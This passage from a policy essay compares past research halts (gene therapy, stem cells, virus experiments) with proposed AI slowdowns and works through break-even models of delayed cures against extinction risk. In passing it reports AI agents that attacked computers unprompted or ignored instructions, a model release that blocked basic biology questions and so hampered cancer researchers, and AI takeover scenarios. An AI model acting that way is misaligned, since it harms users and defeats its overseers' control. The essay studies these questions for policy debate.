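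Halim's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* reports that the FDA suspended all eight trials at the university's gene-therapy institute on 21 January 2000. Other institutions could continue, with more inspections and stricter reporting of side effects. Three years later, the FDA temporarily halted trials that used another type of virus, a retrovirus, in blood stem cells, because two children in a French trial had developed a disease resembling leukaemia. It eased this ban in April 2003, after its advisers discussed safeguards for trials in life-threatening diseases, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

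The setback to gene therapy lasted much longer than these halts. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* describes how public and private funding dried up. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations that gene therapy mostly went away "for at least a decade". In Milan, a team treating children born without a working immune system could enrol only one patient at a time and took eight years to treat the first 14.

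In *Progress and setbacks*, Kapoor and Klueter (2020) used patents to measure research by companies and public institutions on gene therapy and on antibody drugs, which had their own setbacks in the 1990s. After setbacks, patenting fell more among established drug companies than in public research organisations, and more among companies listed on the stock market than among privately financed ones. Companies and their investors therefore chose much of the slowdown themselves, without a regulator ordering it. However, patents are only a rough measure of research and give little indication of when patients got treatments.

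Patients also probably wouldn't have had cures much sooner if the field had kept its funding. In the 1990s, researchers treated almost 4,000 patients in 500 trials with virtually no success, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*. James Wilson, who ran the Pennsylvania institute, told Scientific American that Gelsinger's death set off the decline but that the field was heading for trouble anyway. He had an obvious interest in that view, but the trial results support it.

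Wilson spent the following years looking for safer viruses, concentrating on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which provoke little immune response. Other scientists had shown that AAVs were promising in the mid-1990s, before Gelsinger died. According to *A systematic review of immunosuppressive protocols used in AAV gene therapy*, Europe approved its first AAV therapy in 2012 and the United States approved its first in 2017. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, an AAV therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, which was then the most common genetic cause of death in infants.

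Zolgensma shows why the harm from slowing research is hard to estimate. Roughly 200 American babies a year are born with the severe form of the disease it treats, and without treatment most die or need a ventilator by the age of two. If the crisis delayed the drug by five years, about 1,000 babies missed the chance to be treated. But the drug uses a virus called AAV9, which Wilson's laboratory reported in 2004, after he had turned to safer viruses. If the crisis caused that search, it may have brought the treatment forward. The review *Small populations, big impact* argues that reactions to harm were sometimes disproportionate and delayed treatment for rare diseases, but that each failure also taught researchers something.

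### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. Researchers obtain them by destroying human embryos a few days old, which many people consider wrong. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, which are supplies of cells that descend from one source and keep dividing in the laboratory. Most of these lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them poor candidates for treatments. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

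Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of Bush's policy on stem-cell research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted how often later papers from the United States and abroad cited them each year. American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so a falling American share would not by itself have shown that the policy was responsible. For comparison, they did the same for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It was also a breakthrough of the late 1990s, but the policy did not affect it. They attributed the extra American decline in stem-cell research to the policy and the uncertainty around it.

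After the United States restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, American output in the field was 35 to 40% lower than expected. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003, averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was too small to detect by 2007. Leading universities recovered almost completely because they could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and kept its embryonic work physically separate from federally funded laboratories. Other scientists worked with partners abroad.

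This is careful work, but it measures papers rather than treatments. American output had already halved in 2001, and most of that drop came too early to be an effect of the policy, which was announced that August. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible but hard to prove. Some scientists may also have switched to adult or animal stem cells, which the study would count as a loss even if the new work was just as useful.

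Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, came closer to measuring treatments by counting the new cell therapies that companies began to develop. American companies started 26 in 2002 and ten in 2005, while foreign companies started five and 24 in those years. By 2006 the Americans were ahead again. Of the projects begun between 2001 and 2003, 92% of the American ones failed, compared with 85% of the foreign ones. But only 27 of those projects were foreign, so two more foreign failures would have closed the gap.

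It's also unclear how much Bush's policy contributed to this. Many of these therapies did not use embryonic cells, and figures for single years are weak evidence of a trend. *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (Benda, 2019) reports that American projects recovered quickly after Obama lifted the limit in 2009, but the earlier paper's figures date the recovery to 2006. New state funding, including $3 billion that California voters approved in 2004, may explain the earlier date. Jong told Benda that companies prefer fields where public funding looks secure, which could explain why a limit on one type of cell affected work on others.

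There is no good estimate of how many patients the policy harmed. Some scientists worked around it. Douglas Melton of Harvard used private money to create 17 new embryonic cell lines by 2004, and later found a way to turn stem cells into cells that make insulin. In 2025 Vertex, the company that took over this work, reported that ten of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed to inject insulin a year after receiving a full dose of such cells. Federal money might have brought this result sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

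### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011 a Dutch laboratory and an American one reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work could reveal which natural viruses to watch for, while opponents feared an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the work, which ended up lasting a year.

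The US government went further in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that summer. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects. Officials later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some researchers had objected that they needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines.

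During the pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages and held public meetings. The assessors had too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely a disaster was, so they mostly compared risky experiments with ordinary ones. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a government panel began to review the most dangerous proposals before they could be funded.

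There is no good estimate of how the pause affected later treatments. Some directly relevant work continued during it. Scientists tested remdesivir, which became one of the first drugs for COVID-19, against coronaviruses in cells and mice, and published the results in 2017. Scientists also worked out how to stabilise the MERS virus's spike protein, and several COVID-19 vaccines later used the same technique. Neither project required making a virus more dangerous. This suggests that the pause did not badly damage preparations for COVID-19, but it doesn't show what the halted projects would have found.

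### How AI compares

Medicine lost little when biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, partly because they could list the experiments they were giving up. Amodei's proposed waiting period also restricts only one use of a new model, but a general-purpose model is a tool for every field, so delaying the next one affects all of them. Recombinant DNA also became a tool for most of biology, and the halt did limited harm mainly because it was short. Short waits between AI models would limit the harm in the same way.

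The stem-cell and gene-therapy cases also suggest that a restriction can affect work it does not cover. Drug companies that use AI but never train a frontier model might struggle to raise money if investors lost confidence in the whole field. Alternatively, investors who could no longer fund larger models might put more money into medical uses of existing ones. Neither case shows which outcome is more likely.

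None of the four restrictions began with a fixed end date. The organisers of the 1974 halt did plan a conference, and laboratory tests could help them find out whether altered bacteria could survive and spread. Researchers have no comparable test of whether a very capable AI system is safe, so a slowdown that ended only when companies had proved their systems safe could last much longer than the seven months of the 1974 halt. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids that problem unless officials keep extending it, and the flu researchers' 60-day pause shows how easily that can happen.

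Exemptions helped in every case, but not all of them would suit AI. Bush objected to spending taxpayers' money on new cell lines, so private laboratories could create them without defeating his policy. An AI slowdown would achieve little if one company could keep training stronger models while the others waited. Exempting medical use of finished models is closer to what the NIH did for MERS research, because patients benefit and the dangerous work still stops. The current AI proposals mostly do not restrict such use.

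The 1974 halt also depended on a small community of scientists who knew one another. The NIH paid for most of their research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the later rules. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, which should make an agreement easier to reach and check. But they raise their own money, so no single funder can punish them for breaking it.

AI companies also have much more to lose by waiting. A biologist who obeyed the 1974 letter risked little more than publishing second. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Companies can still pause briefly on their own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. But if only the more careful companies slowed down for a year or more, patients would wait longer for those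 companies' models and the world might be hardly any safer.

Gene therapy stalled the longest of the four, and it is also the one that harmed people before regulators stepped in. This somewhat supports Rao's argument that a slowdown can save time by preventing a disaster. But it is only one case, and the therapies of the 1990s were failing anyway. The public might also react differently to an AI disaster. If agents caused great damage on the internet, governments might restrict agents and leave medical AI alone, or they might restrict everything called AI.

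## How can lives lost to delay be weighed against a catastrophe avoided?

One way to compare the two is to calculate how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to save as many lives as are lost to the delay. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,300. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 0.76 points, or one in 130. Nobody knows whether any of the proposed slowdowns would reduce the risk by either amount.

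### The break-even calculation

Suppose AI will eventually prevent some share of each year's deaths, and a slowdown postpones this. The expected cost in lives is that share, times the deaths per year, times the years of delay. Suppose the slowdown also makes a catastrophe that would kill everyone less likely. The expected number of lives it saves is the fall in probability times the number of people alive. Setting the two equal gives the break-even risk reduction:

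break-even risk reduction = (share of deaths AI would prevent × deaths per year × years of delay) ÷ people alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which makes 62 million a year. The United Nations put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. For a one-year delay and a share of one tenth, the formula gives 0.1 × 62 million × 1 ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.076%.

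The share of deaths prevented is an assumption, and the result depends on it more than on anything else except the length of the delay. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, so a complete cure would prevent about 16% of deaths. The last column of the table, which assumes that all deaths are prevented, is an upper limit because people also die in accidents and wars, which medicine can't stop. The four delays are roughly the longest that a 14-day wait, a 60-to-90-day wait, a cap on compute and a ten-year slowdown, respectively, could cause.

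| Delay to treatments | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would cure all cancer | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.006 points | 0.01 points | 0.06 points |
| 5 months | 0.03 points | 0.05 points | 0.3 points |
| 1 year | 0.08 points | 0.12 points | 0.76 points |
| 10 years | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 7.6 points |

Treatments would arrive gradually, but this doesn't change the total number of lives lost to a delay. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths in its first year, 2% in its second and so on up to 10%, a one-year delay would mean failing to prevent an additional 1% of a year's deaths in each of ten years. That again adds up to a tenth of one year's deaths.

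Whether a slowdown could achieve these reductions depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and a year's slowdown removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points. That would justify a one-year delay in curing cancer, but not in ending all deaths. If the risk is only 0.05%, removing it completely would not make up for a one-year delay in preventing a tenth of deaths. The researchers were guessing, though, and the one-tenth reduction in risk is an invented figure.

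### Years of life, smaller catastrophes and failed slowdowns

Medicine can only postpone death, so health economists often count years of life instead of lives. Bostrom roughly estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which a catastrophe would take away. If patients saved by AI would live another ten years on average, each counts for a quarter as much as a victim of the catastrophe, and the break-even for a one-year delay falls from 0.076 to 0.019 points. Cancer, heart disease and dementia mostly kill older people, so counting years usually favours a slowdown.

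If AI would also stop ageing, a death caused by delay would again count the same as a death in a catastrophe. A patient who died just before the treatment arrived would lose centuries of life, and so would everyone killed in a catastrophe, since they would have had the treatment too. Because AI would then prevent most deaths, the break-even would rise towards 0.76 points. The calculation therefore favours critics of a slowdown most when it uses the most ambitious medical forecasts.

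Many of the catastrophes that worry people would leave most of humanity alive. If an engineered pandemic would kill one person in ten, a slowdown would have to reduce its probability by ten times as much to justify the same delay, or 0.76 percentage points instead of 0.076. The botnet that Amodei fears could cause enormous economic damage while killing few people directly, so a count of lives gives little reason to prevent it, and other harms would have to justify the delay.

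A slowdown may also fail because other companies don't join it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they do, and treatments are delayed by a year either way. To make up for the lives lost, a successful slowdown then has to reduce the risk four times as much, by 0.3 points. But if rivals keep going at full speed, patients can benefit from their models, so a failed slowdown would probably lead to fewer deaths from delay than a successful one. In the worst case, patients wait longer and the risk rises, because the careful companies lose their lead and a careless one builds something dangerous first.

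Bostrom lists further ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and methods could improve during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. A short pause could become a permanent ban. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's voluntary waits are a small example.

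The calculation understates the harm of delay because it leaves out illness that doesn't kill, such as years of pain or dementia, and other dangers that AI might reduce. If dangers such as nuclear war and natural pandemics together had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and AI could halve that chance, every year of delay would raise the break-even by 0.05 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but an increase of that size would matter if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

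### Should people who don't exist yet count?

The calculation so far covers only people alive today, and counting future generations can justify even a long delay if it lowers the risk of extinction. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilisation could spread through space and support a vast number of happy people. Every year of delay permanently loses some of those lives, but he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

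This conclusion follows for a standard utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, whoever has it. Many people reject that view because it lets the interests of hypothetical people outweigh those of everyone alive. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist, or will exist whatever we decide. Someone who holds this view has more reason to want faster AI progress, because people alive today gain nothing from a safe future that begins after they die.

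One intermediate position also counts extinction as a loss to the people who would be born over the next century. At about 130 million births a year, that adds about 13 billion people and lowers the break-even for a one-year delay from 0.076 to about 0.03 points, a change of less than a factor of three.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises a different objection, that AI systems that replaced humanity might spread through the universe themselves. Replacement would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligent life from Earth would still have a long future, so the 2003 argument would not apply. The objection works only for someone who values a universe full of AI systems about as much as one full of human descendants. The 2003 argument still applies for someone who doubts that AI systems can feel anything, or who dislikes what they would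 do.

Most people don't seem to give future generations overwhelming weight. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and extinction. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% dying to extinction was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dying. But about three-quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. One reader, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites the study as evidence that most people are not longtermists, though the second result shows how much that depends on the future people expect.

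### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question from a person-affecting view and was much more favourable to speed. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary ageing and disease.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, and he assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

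The 97% figure is little help in deciding how fast to develop AI, because nobody who wants to slow down by a year is proposing to give up AI for ever. His second model is more useful because it includes the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The table shows the wait that maximises the expected years of life of people now alive.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
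|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting gains little if the research is very slow, and fast research is soon finished. Bostrom also tried valuing distant years less than near ones, by 3% a year. This lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less.

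Bostrom then allows for safety research to speed up once researchers can test the dangerous system itself. In most versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Amodei reasons similarly when he says that a pause in 2023 made little sense but that today's models are worth studying. But Bostrom would hurry until superintelligence is technically possible, while Amodei wants to slow the approach to it.

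In Bostrom's model, fewer people die while waiting for superintelligence if medicine improves without it. If people became confident that such improvements would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Fewer people would die during that wait than during ten years at today's death rates. A government could therefore make a longer slowdown easier to justify by speeding up trials and funding specialised biology models. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although it could greatly change his answer.

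### What his critics say, and a problem with the death rate

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom ignores both future people and what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Patients could reply that nobody has asked for their consent to a delay either. But most medical ethics treats exposing people to a new danger as needing consent far more clearly than withholding a possible benefit from them.

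Another reader, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he wanted to work out what it implies as one part of a more complicated ethics. This is reasonable for a philosopher to do, but it means it would be wrong to quote the 97% as his advice.

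Within the person-affecting view, the model also makes short waits look more than three times as deadly as they would be. To give people 40 more years on average, it assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, whatever their age. By Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the actual figure is about 0.76%.

If a 20% risk of catastrophe falls to 18% after a year's wait, the gain is two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a catastrophe anyway, so the net loss is also about two points and waiting is barely worthwhile. At the actual death rate, the net loss is only 0.6 points. Putting that rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. With a risk of 5%, falling by a tenth each year,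 the best plan is still not to wait at all. Bostrom's case for speed is therefore sound if the risk is low, but at higher risks it depends heavily on the model's simplified death rate.

An average also hides large differences between people. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, while an 80-year-old American has a chance of about 5%. If AI would prevent all deaths and both people cared only about surviving, the young person should accept a year's delay that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while the 80-year-old should refuse unless it cut the risk by about 5 points. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from AI, so a policy that gives them priority would move faster. Old people may accept more delay to protect their grandchildren, but he notes that young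 people also want to save their parents, which is a reason to move faster.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his main model, incomes grow by 2% a year without AI and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which total welfare is the same with and without AI.

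The answer depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction however rich someone already is. At 2 or more, the satisfaction income can bring has an upper limit, and Jones finds these values more plausible.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
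|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because a person who already lives well gains little from more income. Longer life can justify more risk. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) explains that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so it is "just total risk that matters". This is a strong version of the medical argument. In his model, a 5% risk of extinction would be unacceptable without better medicine, but a 25% risk would be acceptable if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

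Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect. In one case where AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of about 90%. Bostrom also gave great weight to the future in a 2003 paper but reached the opposite conclusion. They differ because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, so every later generation would lose the longer lives that AI would bring. In Bostrom's comparison, a delay postpones the benefits but does not prevent them.

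For that reason, Jones's figures do not show that a slowdown is a mistake. Someone who would accept a 29% risk of dying in an operation rather than go without it might still wait a month for a surgeon who could lower the risk to 20%. In his conclusion, Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until further waiting would no longer make it safer. He also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

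### Newer models

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the code had affected the extension's results on pausing. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases. The error is another reason to be cautious about any single figure from these models.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) are much more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that satisfaction has a ceiling and find that society should pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might do better not to build transformative AI at all if some of the risk would remain. They study how much risk to accept in exchange for faster economic growth, so their result fits the left-hand column of Jones's table better than the right and does not address the case for AI based mainly on its cures.

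In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies will build it. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Because the spending might not reduce the risk very much, Jones tried a wide range of assumptions about how well it would work. In most of them, spending at least 1% of national output every year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The average justified spending across his simulations was over 8% of output.

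Spending money on safety need not delay medical treatments. If companies could remove as much risk by hiring more safety researchers as by slowing down for a year, patients would be better off with the hiring. Supporters of a slowdown have to believe that some safety work needs time as well as money. Amodei and Bostrom both argue that it does, because researchers can study a dangerous model only after it exists, and a fast-moving company replaces it before they have finished.

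People who are pessimistic about humanity's survival may have less reason to make sacrifices for safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how a risk of extinction, like ordinary mortality, makes people discount the future. If someone thinks there is an even chance that something else will soon destroy humanity, preventing an AI catastrophe saves half as many expected years of life as it otherwise would. That belief also halves the value of a cure, so it doesn't clearly favour either side in the dispute over delay.

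### Emma Pierson's choice

In June 2026 Emma Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of cancer, explained in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* why she hopes AI progress will be delayed. Amodei was her mentor when she was a student, and they both wanted to use AI to detect cancer. She was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed. Women with her mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who has the same mutation, had breast cancer at 45.

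Her reasons are partly about medicine. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because it can't practise on patients as it can practise chess, and she thinks scientists could get more out of the AI they already have. If she is right, she would lose little by waiting, and less than the essay's title suggests.

Her other reason is that institutions can't keep up. Anthropic temporarily blocked most basic biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, because it feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons. That made the new model far less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A few days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time. The rushed release didn't help cancer researchers, and a slower one with better filters might have helped them sooner.

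Other patients may not share her doubts about a cure, and someone with a year to live can't wait for better institutions. By the reasoning of Marc Andreessen's manifesto, her preference would lead to other people's deaths. But a similar objection applies to Andreessen, who would expose people to a danger many of them don't want.

### Known harms and speculative ones

Some critics reject the whole calculation because it weighs real deaths against imaginary ones. People are dying of cancer today, they argue, while no AI system has come close to wiping out humanity. Policymakers usually give more weight to harms they can measure, and for good reason, since multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous disaster can justify almost anything.

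Only the number of deaths is measured. The share of them that AI would prevent and the time by which a slowdown would postpone this are both forecasts. AI has helped find a few useful treatments, and AI agents have attacked computers without being told to, but neither fact comes close to showing that AI will cure most diseases or end humanity. Both sides multiply a known number of people by a guess, so anyone who dismisses one guess for lack of evidence should be just as strict with the other.

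The two guesses are also connected. Jones observes that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity's existence. Anyone using the formula should therefore not assume that AI will end all disease with negligible risk, or that it could cause extinction but would do little for medicine.

Amodei's objection to "cosmic dice" changes how to use the formula, because the medical harm from a delay depends on how long it lasts, while the reduction in risk depends on what companies do with the time. He thinks they can make the risks very small, though never zero, with the right choices about safeguards, testing and training. A company that spends 60 days finding out why its agents ignore instructions may well achieve the reduction needed. If it spends them preparing a product launch, patients wait just as long without any reduction in risk.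 Supporters of a slowdown therefore need to say what safety work it would make possible and how anyone would know that the work had succeeded.

### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI companies to be careful. Some earlier polls, unlike the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, included a drawback of slowing down in the question. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. In the Axios Harris Poll of the same year, 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right, even if this delayed breakthroughs.

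None of these polls named the medical trade-off. Respondents asked about "breakthroughs" might have thought of a better phone as easily as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and few people would say they don't want companies to get things right. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. People can believe this and still want a slowdown, especially if they expect specialised models to do that work.

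Fewer people would probably support slowing down if a poll asked about delaying a cancer treatment by a year, though some of that support might return if the question also mentioned a risk of extinction. Age may not affect people's preferences in the way Bostrom's model suggests. Older people have the most to gain from early cures, but about nine in ten baby boomers in the Harris poll preferred the slower approach, a larger share than in any younger generation.
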